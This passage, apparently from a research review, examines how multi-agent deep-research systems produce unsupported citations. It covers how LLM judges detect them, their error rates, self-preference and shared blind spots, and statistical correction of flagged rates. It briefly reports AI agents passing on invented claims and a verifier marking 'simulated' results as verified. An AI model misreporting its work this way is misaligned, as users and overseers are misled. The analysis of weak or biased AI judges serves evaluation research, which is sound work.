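Based on the diagnosis, Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. One change replaced the researcher's notes with raw snippets from the pages the notes cited. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The table gives each average with its standard error.

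| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Raw snippets instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The standard errors are too large for a firm conclusion that the snippets or the instruction improved recall, although Hirsch and colleagues describe the gains as substantial. Recall was 5.2 points higher with the snippets. If the versions' results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be √(3.9² + 4.1²), or about 5.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16. For the instruction, the interval would run from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 15.

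Comparing the versions question by question could give more precise estimates, because they all answered the same questions and some questions are hard for every version. Either gain would be statistically significant only if the versions' scores on individual questions had a correlation of about 0.75 or more, and the paper doesn't report that correlation. The gain in precision from the snippets is more convincing. It is 6.5 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 13.6 even without comparing question by question.

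There is better evidence that the instruction changed the orchestrator's behaviour. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% of its final errors to 13%. But citation errors overall fell only from 70% to 60%, so other kinds of citation error must have risen from about 22% to 47%. The orchestrator may have started adding citations that didn't cover everything in the sentence. The researcher's share of all final errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, as one would expect if fewer searches stopped at the orchestrator.

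### Blame for repeating a bad input

An agent that faithfully repeats a false claim passes the local test. In one AI-Q run, the researcher invented a way to resize a group of Google cloud servers on a schedule, including commands that don't appear in the official documentation it cited. The orchestrator shortened this to a vaguer claim, kept the citation and passed the test.

This is probably unfair, because AI-Q normally attaches snippets from the cited pages, and the orchestrator could have checked the note against them. The local test doesn't account for this because it looks only for passages that support the sentence and ignores any that contradict it.

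Agents often fail to act on evidence of an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs, mostly from two agent systems answering questions. In 68 of them, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A language model classified the runs, and the study doesn't measure how well its labels agree with people's.

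Studies disagree about which agent is at fault when one makes an error and another repeats it without checking. For example, the researcher might write "cycling is growing 12% a year [1]", and the orchestrator might copy this without reopening source 1, though it could easily have done so.

- Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. That is the researcher's.
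- Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, also blame the researcher, because they trace a hallucination to its root instead of the step that repeats it.
- Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, mark every step that introduces or relies on an unsupported claim, so both agents are at fault.
- *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest one after which success is impossible. While the orchestrator can still reopen the page, the run can succeed, so the orchestrator is at fault for publishing the claim.

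Under the last definition, the researcher would be at fault if the orchestrator had no way to open the page. Under the other three, the orchestrator's ability to check doesn't affect which agent is at fault. The last definition may be more useful for deciding where to add a check, but a developer who wants to know where false claims come from should use one of the others. Recording the researcher's error and the orchestrator's missed check separately would serve both purposes.

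An agent can also repeat a false claim without endorsing it. If the orchestrator writes "the researcher reports 12% a year, but the page covers only one year", it has caught the error. A judge that flags any sentence containing a wrong value would still count the orchestrator's sentence as a hallucination.

Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found this problem in an earlier version of the same research. Teams of three agents planned trips, and one agent's instructions named the wrong destination. Letting the agents read all of each other's messages appeared to raise the hallucination rate from 0.289 to 0.554. When three new judges counted only the wrong values that agents asserted as their own, the change was −0.02 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.00).

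Of 50 messages from agents that had read the wrong destination, the judges found that 49 attributed it to somebody else and none asserted it. People haven't yet checked these labels, and the agents had been told to point out discrepancies. But a method that ignores who is making a claim could blame the only agent that pointed out the error.

### How other methods compare

Other automatic methods have had trouble finding the faulty step in a whole trace. In Zhang, Yin and colleagues' tests on 184 failures, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a method can name the right agent but choose the wrong one of that agent's steps. The best model in Liu and colleagues' tests found the right step in 41.1% of hallucinated runs, though they had removed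 the runs on which four models already agreed. Human annotators initially agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases.

Wang, Feng and colleagues studied deep research. Their method, DRIFT, lists an agent's claims, checks the evidence for each one and traces which later steps depend on the unsupported claims. DRIFT raised the best model's accuracy at finding the first error from 11.3% to 24.1%. They also found errors in 36.9% of runs that ended with a correct answer, so a developer who studies only failed runs would miss many unsupported claims.

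These figures are not directly comparable with Hirsch and colleagues' 76%. That figure covers one sentence at a time, with the agent's inputs shown beside it, while the other methods search an entire run for one step. Most of the other studies also start from a wrong answer, which may come from a bad plan rather than a false claim.

The labels used to score these methods can also be wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 hand-built runs in Zhang, Yin and colleagues' dataset. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset attributes 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator.

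*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Hirsch and colleagues' finding that most errors start with the orchestrator. The study divided each run into three equal stages. For the deep research agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to later errors occurred in the first stage. The study used questions that had caused many hallucinations in other systems.

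Much of the disagreement may arise because Zhan and colleagues trace a chain of errors back to its root, while Hirsch and colleagues stop at the last agent to fail. Zhan and colleagues' figure also leaves out errors that didn't lead to others, such as a citation dropped in the final draft. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns that the source of a spreading error isn't necessarily the decisive error.

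Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, avoid having to choose a single stopping point. They compare a run with a reference run of the same task and score how much worse each agent did. They then subtract the part that earlier agents explain:

own decline = agent's decline − sum of (weight × decline of each earlier agent)

Suppose the researcher's score falls by 0.4, the orchestrator's falls by 0.5, and the weight linking them is 0.8. The orchestrator's own decline is 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.18; a negative result would count as zero. The researcher's own decline is the full 0.4 because no agent comes before it. The researcher is therefore the better agent to repair, even though the orchestrator's score fell by more. The method needs a reference run and weights estimated from many earlier runs, so it suits a developer testing a system better than an official checking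 one report.

Methods that start from a faulty sentence can't identify which agent caused an omission. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 pairs of conflicting figures in sets of business documents and asked agents to report any problems. When a lead agent had to delegate all the reading, its workers together found both figures in 68.7% of cases, but both reached the lead in only 24.4%. The final report identified the conflict in 13.2% of cases. An agent working alone found both figures less often, in 50.2% of cases, but identified the conflict slightly more often, in 16.2%.

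If the agent researching cycling left the previous year's fall out of its note, the orchestrator's sentence about the 12% rise could still pass every local test. To find the omission, an evaluator would have to start from the pages the agent opened and check which of their facts reached the orchestrator.

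## How a model judges factual support, and where it goes wrong

A judge usually decides whether the text supports the claim, both in scoring citations and in tracing a bad sentence back to an agent. If the judge wrongly passes "cycling is growing 12% a year", the orchestrator gets credit for an invented trend. If it wrongly rejects a faithful note, a developer may try to fix an agent that works.

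### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives a claim, the text of its source and a rubric (written instructions for reaching a verdict). *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight general language models as judges of web citations. Under its rubric, the judge checks whether the claim's facts, numbers and dates appear on the page, whether they match, and whether anything contradicts them. It then returns 1 or 0 with an explanation. For the orchestrator's sentence, it should return 0 and explain that source 1 covers only one rise.

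The wording of a rubric can cause errors. Leung and colleagues separately asked judges whether each page was relevant to the claim. The instructions mentioned "supporting information", so judges disagreed about pages that were on the right topic but contradicted the claim. This was the most common reason they disagreed about relevance.

Some rubrics allow more verdicts than yes or no. The one in *Verifiable by Construction* forbids outside knowledge and has the judge reason before it chooses full support, partial support, no support or contradiction. If any point in a claim is contradicted, the judge must mark the whole claim as contradicted. When two verdicts seem equally justified, it must choose the one less favorable to the claim. This tie-breaking rule is cautious, but it also raises the measured share of unsupported claims.

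In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the judge also reports whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim, how confident it is, and how much of the claim the evidence covers. A program accepts "supported" only if the judge rated at least one passage as supporting the claim with confidence of 0.6 or more and reported that the evidence covers the claim. If some passages support the claim and others contradict it, the verdict has to be "conflicting evidence". These rules catch a judge whose verdict doesn't follow from its own reading, but not one that misreads the passages and gives a verdict consistent with that misreading.

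### Three kinds of judge

The judges that need the least computation are small entailment models like the one Cao and Dou used. Many can read only short texts. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore slide a 600-character window through the source in steps of 300 characters, and count a claim as supported if any window supports it. If a claim combines a figure from the top of a page with one from the bottom, there may be no single window that contains both.

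A prompted general model can read long pages and follow a detailed rubric, but a more expensive one isn't necessarily better. In Leung and colleagues' test of eight judges, the most expensive cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences among all eight on factual support were within the margin of error. The margins were wide because only about 115 of the 624 claim-source pairs were supported.

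A panel uses several general models as judges. FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for a long answer based only on that document. Each judge passes the answer only if every claim that needs support has it. The benchmark averages the judges' scores, mainly so that no company's models benefit from a judge that favours them. The first version used three judges, and the second, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), uses two.

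The table shows how often each judge agreed with people, calculated from the published results. The detection rate is the share of unsupported answers that the judge caught, and the false alarm rate is the share of supported answers that it wrongly flagged. The two panels used different test sets, so their rows aren't directly comparable.

| Panel | Judge | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
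| First | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 11% |
| First | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 5% |
| First | GPT-4o | 68% | 17% |
| Second | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 17% |
| Second | GPT-5 | 68% | 27% |

A panel's average pass rate can be close to the true rate even when its verdicts on individual answers are unreliable. In the first test, people judged 84.7% of the answers fully supported, while the three judges' pass rates were 82.0%, 88.9% and 75.1%, which average 82.0%. The missed errors and the false alarms largely cancelled out. The average is therefore useful for comparing models on a leaderboard, but an official can't use it to judge whether a particular report is sound.

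### Cohen's kappa and why high agreement can mean little

Suppose people have labelled 100 claims and found 90 of them supported. A judge that always answers "supported" agrees with people 90% of the time and never catches an error. Cohen's kappa (κ), which Hirsch and colleagues used to compare their judge with people, exposes this because it allows for chance agreement. That depends on how often the judge and the people each choose each answer:

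chance agreement = 0.90 × 1.00 + 0.10 × 0.00 = 0.90

κ = (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0

Another judge might catch eight of the ten unsupported claims and wrongly flag nine of the 90 supported ones. It would agree with people on 89 claims, one fewer than the useless judge. But it would pass 83 claims and flag 17, so chance agreement would be 0.90 × 0.83 + 0.10 × 0.17 = 0.764, and κ would be (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53.

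With one of the seven prompts Jacovi and colleagues tried, GPT-4o agreed with people on 83.7% of answers but passed 61 of the 62 unsupported ones. Its κ was about zero, which made it almost as useless as the judge in the example. With another prompt, the same model caught 82% of the unsupported answers but wrongly flagged 39% of the supported ones. The prompt may therefore matter as much as the model, and an evaluator who reports only the judge's name leaves it out.

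κ doesn't reveal which kind of mistake a judge makes. In Leung and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini had a κ of 0.58 and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.59. Working back from the published figures, the first caught 86% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18% of supported ones. The second caught 98% but wrongly flagged 47%. A team that deletes every flagged claim would lose nearly half its good ones with the second judge.

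κ can also look alarmingly low when unsupported claims are rare. Goo and colleagues had several judges check the same 300 cited sentences from research agents. Two of them, GPT-4o and a small model called AttrScore-3B, agreed on 92.3% of the sentences, with a κ of only 0.26. In this case the low figure is a fair warning. GPT-4o flagged 20 sentences and AttrScore flagged 13, but only five were the same.

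### How accurate current judges are

Benchmarks of judges often report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. A judge that passes everything scores below 50%. Onweller and colleagues note that in 2024, even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only about 80% on AttributionBench, a yes-or-no test of whether sources support claims. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 judges on examples from 14 benchmarks. The best, OpenAI's o1, scored 88.7% when given nine worked examples.

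| Test | What the judge decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AttributionBench, 2024 | Whether sources support a claim | About 80% macro-F1 |
| Seo and colleagues, 2025 | Whether a document supports a statement | 88.7% macro-F1 (best judge) |
| *The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025 | Whether a document supports every claim in a long answer | 65.3% macro-F1 (best judge) |
| Leung and colleagues, 2026 | Whether a web page supports a cited sentence | κ of 0.58 to 0.70 |

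The FACTS result is probably so low because small errors add up over a long answer. If a judge had an independent 1.5% chance of wrongly rejecting each supported claim, it would reject about 26% of flawless answers containing 20 claims. That is close to GPT-5's false alarm rate of 27% for whole answers. Splitting a report into claims therefore makes the judge's task easier and shows where the problem is.

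None of these tests includes the current leading models, which may well do better. But evaluators often choose smaller models for this job, since a report with hundreds of citations needs hundreds of verdicts.

A judge's error rates also depend on what it judges. The table shows results for three of Goo and colleagues' judges. The first two columns come from 208 scientific claims that people labelled, and the last comes from the 300 sentences that agents wrote.

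| Judge | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of agents' sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, trained to judge attribution | 54% | 10% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o, a prompted general model | 92% | 54% | 6.7% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a small entailment model | 97% | 75% | 17.7% |

The unsupported rate for the same agents' work ranged from about 3% to 18% across the study's five judges. Goo and colleagues attribute much of this range to false alarms by the stricter judges, and conclude that published rates are comparable only if they come from the same judge and procedure.

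The false alarm rates in the table can't hold for the agents' sentences, though. A judge that wrongly flagged 75% of supported sentences and caught nearly all the unsupported ones would have flagged at least 75% of the sample, but DeBERTa flagged under 18%. Perhaps the agents' sentences were closer to their sources' wording than the scientific claims were, which would make support easier to recognise.

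These three judges differ in strictness mainly because they set different thresholds for calling a claim supported. They are about equally good at telling supported scientific claims from unsupported ones. Given one of each, any of the three judges would give the supported claim the higher score 87% to 90% of the time.

### When the human labels are wrong

These results depend on the human labels being right. To check the labels, Seo and colleagues had four large models judge 1,749 examples from their 14 benchmarks. When a model disagreed with the human label, language models ran three further checks on its reasoning. Two people then inspected each of the 344 examples that remained.

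Of these 344 examples, the original label was wrong in 117, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. So at least 6.7% of the whole collection was mislabelled and 9.1% was ambiguous. These shares probably don't apply to the benchmarks as published, because Seo and colleagues had already removed about 42% of the examples they started with as unverifiable.

Much of the ambiguity came from missing context or vague language. In one example, a judge had to know that "Red Devils" and "United" were names for the same football club. Similarly, "counted trips rose 12%" supports "cycling rose 12%" only if a reader would accept the count as a measure of cycling.

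Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the judges' ranking. The table gives each judge's macro-F1, with its rank among the nine in brackets.

| Judge | Original labels | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck, a small model trained for the task | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen 32B with reasoning training | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
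| Llama 70B with reasoning training | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

On the cleaned labels, a small specialised model was four points worse than o1 as a judge, but the original labels could have led a developer to conclude that it was better.

However, the cleaning may have favoured the large models. People inspected an example only if at least one of four large models had disagreed with its label, so any mistake that all four shared with the original annotators would have stayed in the data, even if MiniCheck had been right. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and could easily make the same mistakes. I think the finding that bad labels can change a ranking is secure, but the new order is less certain. Inspecting a random sample of the examples where all four models agreed with the label would help to settle it.

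### Source text cut short

Shortening a source page, as Onweller and colleagues did for their relevance check, can make a supported claim look unsupported. Goo and colleagues report that keeping only a fixed opening portion of each source raised the apparent rate of unsupported claims "severalfold". An earlier version of their comparison shortened the text for GPT-4o but not for the other judges, which would have made GPT-4o look stricter than it was.

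A high average can hide sources that the judge mostly didn't see. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026), the judges saw an average of 94.9% of each source in one dataset, but as little as 11.7% of the longest ones. The study didn't measure how much this affected its results. An evaluator can avoid this uncertainty by recording how much of each source the judge read and by reporting "not found in the part we checked" separately from "unsupported".

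### Answering from memory

A model judging support should ignore what it already knows about the subject. To test this, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the two answers matched. They then replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. For example, if the new reference for a question about a goalkeeper names someone who never played football, a judge following its instructions should accept a candidate answer that gives that name.

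The table shows the judges' accuracy on science questions when the wrong reference was a random answer of the same type. Half the candidates matched the reference, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

| Judge | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning before it answers | 99.0% | 85.2% |
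| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judge's memory seems to be the cause, because accuracy hardly changed when the replacement was an answer that the judge itself believed. Neither detailed instructions and worked examples nor a larger model of the same type solved the problem. The two models that reason before answering did far better, though GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways that might also explain the improvement.

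*Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may still be at risk, but its direct evidence about judges comes from reading cases where GPT-4o disagreed with people.

The judges in Lee and colleagues' study graded short answers rather than comparing claims with documents, so the size of the effect may be different for citation checks. The risk for citations is greatest when the subject is well known. A judge may well have memorized a famous date, but probably not the number of cycling trips a city counted in 2024. If it relies on the memorized date, it may pass a correct claim that the cited page doesn't support, or reject a claim that accurately reports what an incorrect page says.

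### Partial support, several sources and numbers

Leung and colleagues tested judges on known errors by altering about 60% of the cited claims in a report. They used 19 kinds of alteration, such as changing a date, reversing cause and effect or mixing true and false details. The judges rejected nearly all the claims that had been turned into their opposites. They did worst on partial truths, understated figures and statements credited to the wrong person, but still rejected about 86% of each. The errors they missed could include a partial truth such as "cycling is growing 12% a year", where the figure is right but the rest is wrong.

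Wrongly rejecting good claims was a bigger problem. Each judge rejected between 18% and 47% of them. The judges also sometimes gave scores of 0.5, although the rubric allowed only 0 and 1. This happened at least once in 29% of the decisions on which the judges who helped set the labels disagreed.

Claims that draw on several facts are particularly hard for small models. In Seo and colleagues' tests, the small model MiniCheck scored 82.0% on a group of mostly single-step examples, slightly ahead of some much larger models. It scored 74.9% on HoVer, whose claims require several steps of reasoning, and 59.3% on CoverBench, which includes financial tables. When given worked examples, o1 scored 85.3% on HoVer and 75.1% on CoverBench.

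Training can close part of that gap. Seo and colleagues generated claims that depended on a chain of facts from several Wikipedia pages, then made some of them false by removing a page or changing a detail. Adding these claims to a small model's training data raised its score from 75.6% to 81.0% on HoVer and from 58.5% to 66.0% on CoverBench.

It is often unclear how closely a number in a report must match its source. If the source gives 1,000.3 and the report gives 1,000, most readers would accept the difference, but a strict judge might not. About 10% of the ambiguous examples that Seo and colleagues found were about rounding and precision. A rubric can settle many of these cases by stating how much rounding it allows.

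### Confident wording and favouring related models

There is much less evidence on whether confident wording makes a judge more likely to accept an unsupported claim. The judges usually caught the exaggerations and overgeneralisations among Leung and colleagues' alterations, but these change a claim's content, not just its tone. A proper test would present the same unsupported claim once with "possibly" and once with "clearly".

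A related worry is that judges reward length. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found that judges rated longer answers higher, but the link practically disappeared after controlling for human ratings of the same answers.

Their main question was whether judges favour their own work. A judge that rates its own answers highly may just be a good writer, so they estimated the favouritism left over after allowing for quality:

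judge's rating = baseline + *b* × human rating + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers

Nine models wrote and rated answers to 596 prompts, and three people rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude models also favoured answers from other models made by the same company. This favouritism often raised scores only slightly, but the models' average scores were so close that a difference of 0.02 could change their ranking.

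Most models showed little or no favouritism towards their own answers when rating faithfulness, the measure closest to factual support. But Mistral Large favoured its own answers, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down.

Judges' favouritism towards their own answers can be stronger in yes-or-no verdicts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges on requirements that a program could check. When an answer had failed a requirement, judges could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 20% of other models' failures might wrongly pass over 30% of its own. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The requirements concerned following instructions and writing code, so the results are evidence about yes-or-no judging in general and not about judging factual support.

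Other weaknesses affect only comparisons between answers. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B's scores for two answers conflicted with its choice between them in 23.3% of pairs. The model also sometimes chose A over B and B over C, but not A over C. Judges may also favour whichever answer comes first. These problems can't arise in the same form when a judge checks one claim against one source, so a study of preferences is a poor guide to how often a citation checker will fail.

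### The circularity argument

Agents write unsupported claims partly because they misread their sources. Even a judge that shows no favouritism will tend to misread the same passages if it is built on the same model, or on one trained in much the same way. It will therefore pass many of the claims that the agents got wrong, and its score on a benchmark of other errors will not reflect this.

The effect is strongest if the agents have already checked their own work. Suppose a model catches 80% of unsupported claims in a benchmark. A team built on that model drafts 100 unsupported claims and removes 80 when it checks its work. A judge with the same detection rate, but whose errors are independent of the team's, would catch about 16 of the remaining 20. A judge that makes exactly the same errors as the team would catch none, so the report would get a perfect score with 20 unsupported claims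 still in it.

Real models fall between these two cases. In tests that included deciding whether evidence supports a claim, Li and Hai found strongly correlated errors even between models from different makers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that judges favour models that behave like them, so choosing a judge from another company may not be enough.

But a judge can find errors in the work of agents that run on its own model. Hirsch and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to trace errors in MS-Agent, whose researcher and reporter also ran on GPT-5 mini, and the judge found mistakes in roughly half of their sentences. It may have missed others. People checked its verdicts only on AI-Q, whose agents ran on different models, so nobody has measured what it misses in its own model's work.

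Benchmarks can also be circular when the models being tested helped to label them. In Leung and colleagues' study, six language models proposed the labels, and two of them were also among the eight judges being tested. A person reviewed all the labels and settled the disagreements. If all six models made the same mistake, only this reviewer could have caught it, after seeing their unanimous verdict. On the 115 disputed decisions about support, each model agreed with the reviewer only 43% to 67% of the time, which suggests that the human review mattered.

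Adding more judges doesn't remove the problem. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between judges to decide which ones are worth an expert's time, but stresses that judges that share a bias can agree and still be wrong. It recommends that experts grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores.

### Whether checking is easier than writing

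The usual reply is that a judge has an easier task than the agents. The orchestrator has to choose facts from dozens of notes, combine them and attach the right citations, while the judge only has to check one claim against one page. If the orchestrator attached the wrong source because it was handling too much text, the same model could spot the mistake when given just the claim and the cited page. GPT-5 mini's verdicts on MS-Agent fit this explanation, as do the high rates at which judges caught Leung and colleagues' altered claims.

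But those alterations may be easier to catch than agents' own mistakes. Goo and colleagues set AttrScore's threshold so that it caught 90% of citations to an unrelated passage from the right paper. At that threshold, it caught only 37% of claims that people had found to be contradicted by a passage on the same subject. Agents' errors probably fall between these two kinds. Even if checking is easier than writing on average, it may still fail on the claims that misled the agent.

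The judge's reply also becomes less reliable as the source gets longer. One good passage is enough to establish support, but the judge can't be sure that support is missing until it has read the whole source. On a long page it has to search as well as compare, and searching is one of the tasks the agents fail at. Dividing the page into windows ensures that the judge sees all of it, but makes it harder to connect facts that are far apart.

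Accuracy on specialist claims varies. In Seo and colleagues' cleaned data, both o1 and the openly available Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.2% on scientific claims after seeing worked examples, although there were only 89 such claims. Technical vocabulary alone doesn't seem to make a judge fail when it has a short, relevant text to check the claim against.

Factual support is harder to judge in law, because a proposition can run over several sentences and the cited authority can be an entire case. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), prompts that directed the judge to the cited page improved recall but also raised the false positive rate by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points. The study also used a model to create test cases by altering the part of a source that a citation relied on, but the model often altered something irrelevant. Checking a citation is no easier than writing one for a model that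 can't identify which part of the source matters to the claim.

A judge that checks a whole trace mostly loses the advantage of comparing one claim with one text, because it has to work out which of hundreds of messages bear on the error. The methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested on complete logs rarely found the faulty step. Checking one sentence at a time, as Hirsch and colleagues do, restores much of the advantage, but the judge still has to find the right supporting passages.

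## Estimating true error rates from an imperfect judge

A judge that often gets individual claims wrong can still be used to estimate how many of a team's claims are unsupported, but the evaluator needs to know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake on that team's work. Measuring this takes some human labelling.

### The correction

A judge flags the unsupported claims it catches and the supported claims it wrongly rejects, so:

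flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

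Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. If it flags 31% of a team's claims, the true rate of unsupported claims is (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 30%.

The correction changes little here because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. For this judge, they would cancel exactly if a third of the claims were unsupported. The judge flags too many claims when the unsupported share is lower than that and too few when it is higher.

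| True rate | Judge flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7% | 7% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 30% | 31.0% | 77% |
| 60% | 52.0% | 92% |

If 5% of claims are unsupported, 1,000 claims include 50 unsupported ones. The judge flags 40 of these and also 95 of the 950 supported claims, so only 40 of its 135 flags are correct. A team that deleted every flagged claim would remove more than two supported claims for each unsupported one. The correction recovers the true 5% rate but can't identify which 40 of the flagged claims are unsupported.

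### Audits of rare errors

False alarms matter most when errors are rare, as fabricated references are in published papers. A checker that wrongly flagged 1% of real references would flag about 1.1 million of the 111 million that Zhao and colleagues audited. They kept false alarms out of their estimates by subtracting the normal rate of unmatched titles, which is the numerator of the correction. They didn't divide by the denominator, so their estimates are too low if the search misses some fabrications. If it caught 80% of them, the 0.39% rate they found on arXiv would imply a true rate of about 0.5%.

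Real checkers can have false alarm rates far above 1%. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checkers on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. At those rates, if 0.2% of the references in a collection were bad, only about 1 in 260 flags would be right. Another tool, HalRef, flagged 73% of the bad references and 75% of the good ones. The correction is useless for such a tool because it works only if the detection rate is higher than the false alarm rate, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes.

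False alarms can account for an entire result. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes a second audit, prompted by a reader's question. The program used in the first audit had read the references from PDFs, where lost spaces joined identifiers to the text after them. The second audit used the papers' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations flagged in the first audit matched any of the 13.

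The second audit's automatic search wasn't accurate enough on its own either. It flagged 49 candidates, of which five were fabrications, and missed the other eight fabrications, giving a detection rate of 38% and a false alarm rate of 0.49%. If İlter had put the false alarm rate at 0.40%, the corrected estimate would have been 0.38%, more than double the actual rate of fabrication. When errors are this rare, somebody has to read the flagged references, because a small mistake in the false alarm rate can badly distort the estimate.

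### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the claims it is measuring as on the claims people labelled. This assumption can fail when an evaluator compares two teams. In this invented example, the judge is more lenient towards Team Y, perhaps because Team Y's agents run on a model related to the judge's.

| | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of unsupported claims | 20% | 25% |
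| Judge's detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| Judge's false alarm rate | 15% | 5% |
| Flagged rate | 30.0% | 18.8% |
| Corrected with the average error rates (75% and 10%) | 30.8% | 13.5% |
| Corrected with each team's own error rates | 20% | 25% |

The judge ranks Team X as worse, although Team X is better. Correcting both teams' flagged rates with the same error rates widens this mistaken gap from 11 points to 17. This correction cannot reverse the order, because it subtracts the same number from both flagged rates and divides both by the same number. An evaluator therefore needs human labels for each team.

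Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. A judge marked two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The judge's detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 0.38 on the second model's answers but by only 0.09 on the first model's, where it did little better than guessing.

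Using a judge's error rates measured on other material can also give impossible results. For example, the rates that Goo and colleagues measured for DeBERTa-NLI on scientific claims would put the true rate among their agents' sentences at about −260%. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but a smaller mismatch would produce a wrong number that looks plausible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges a milder version of this risk. It measured a judge's error rates on comparisons involving AI-written reviews and also applied them to comparisons between human reviews.

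The judge's error rates must also use the same unit as the flagged rate, so a detection rate for whole reports can't correct a flagged rate for single claims. A flagged rate of zero may mean only that the judge can't recognise the errors. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that found about a fifth of known failure patterns flagged nothing in one batch, and only human labels could show whether the batch was free of failures.

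Too few human labels make the corrected rate imprecise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimate its variance as:

[*F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + *T*²*D*(1 − *D*)/*u* + (1 − *T*)²*A*(1 − *A*)/*s*] / (*D* − *A*)²

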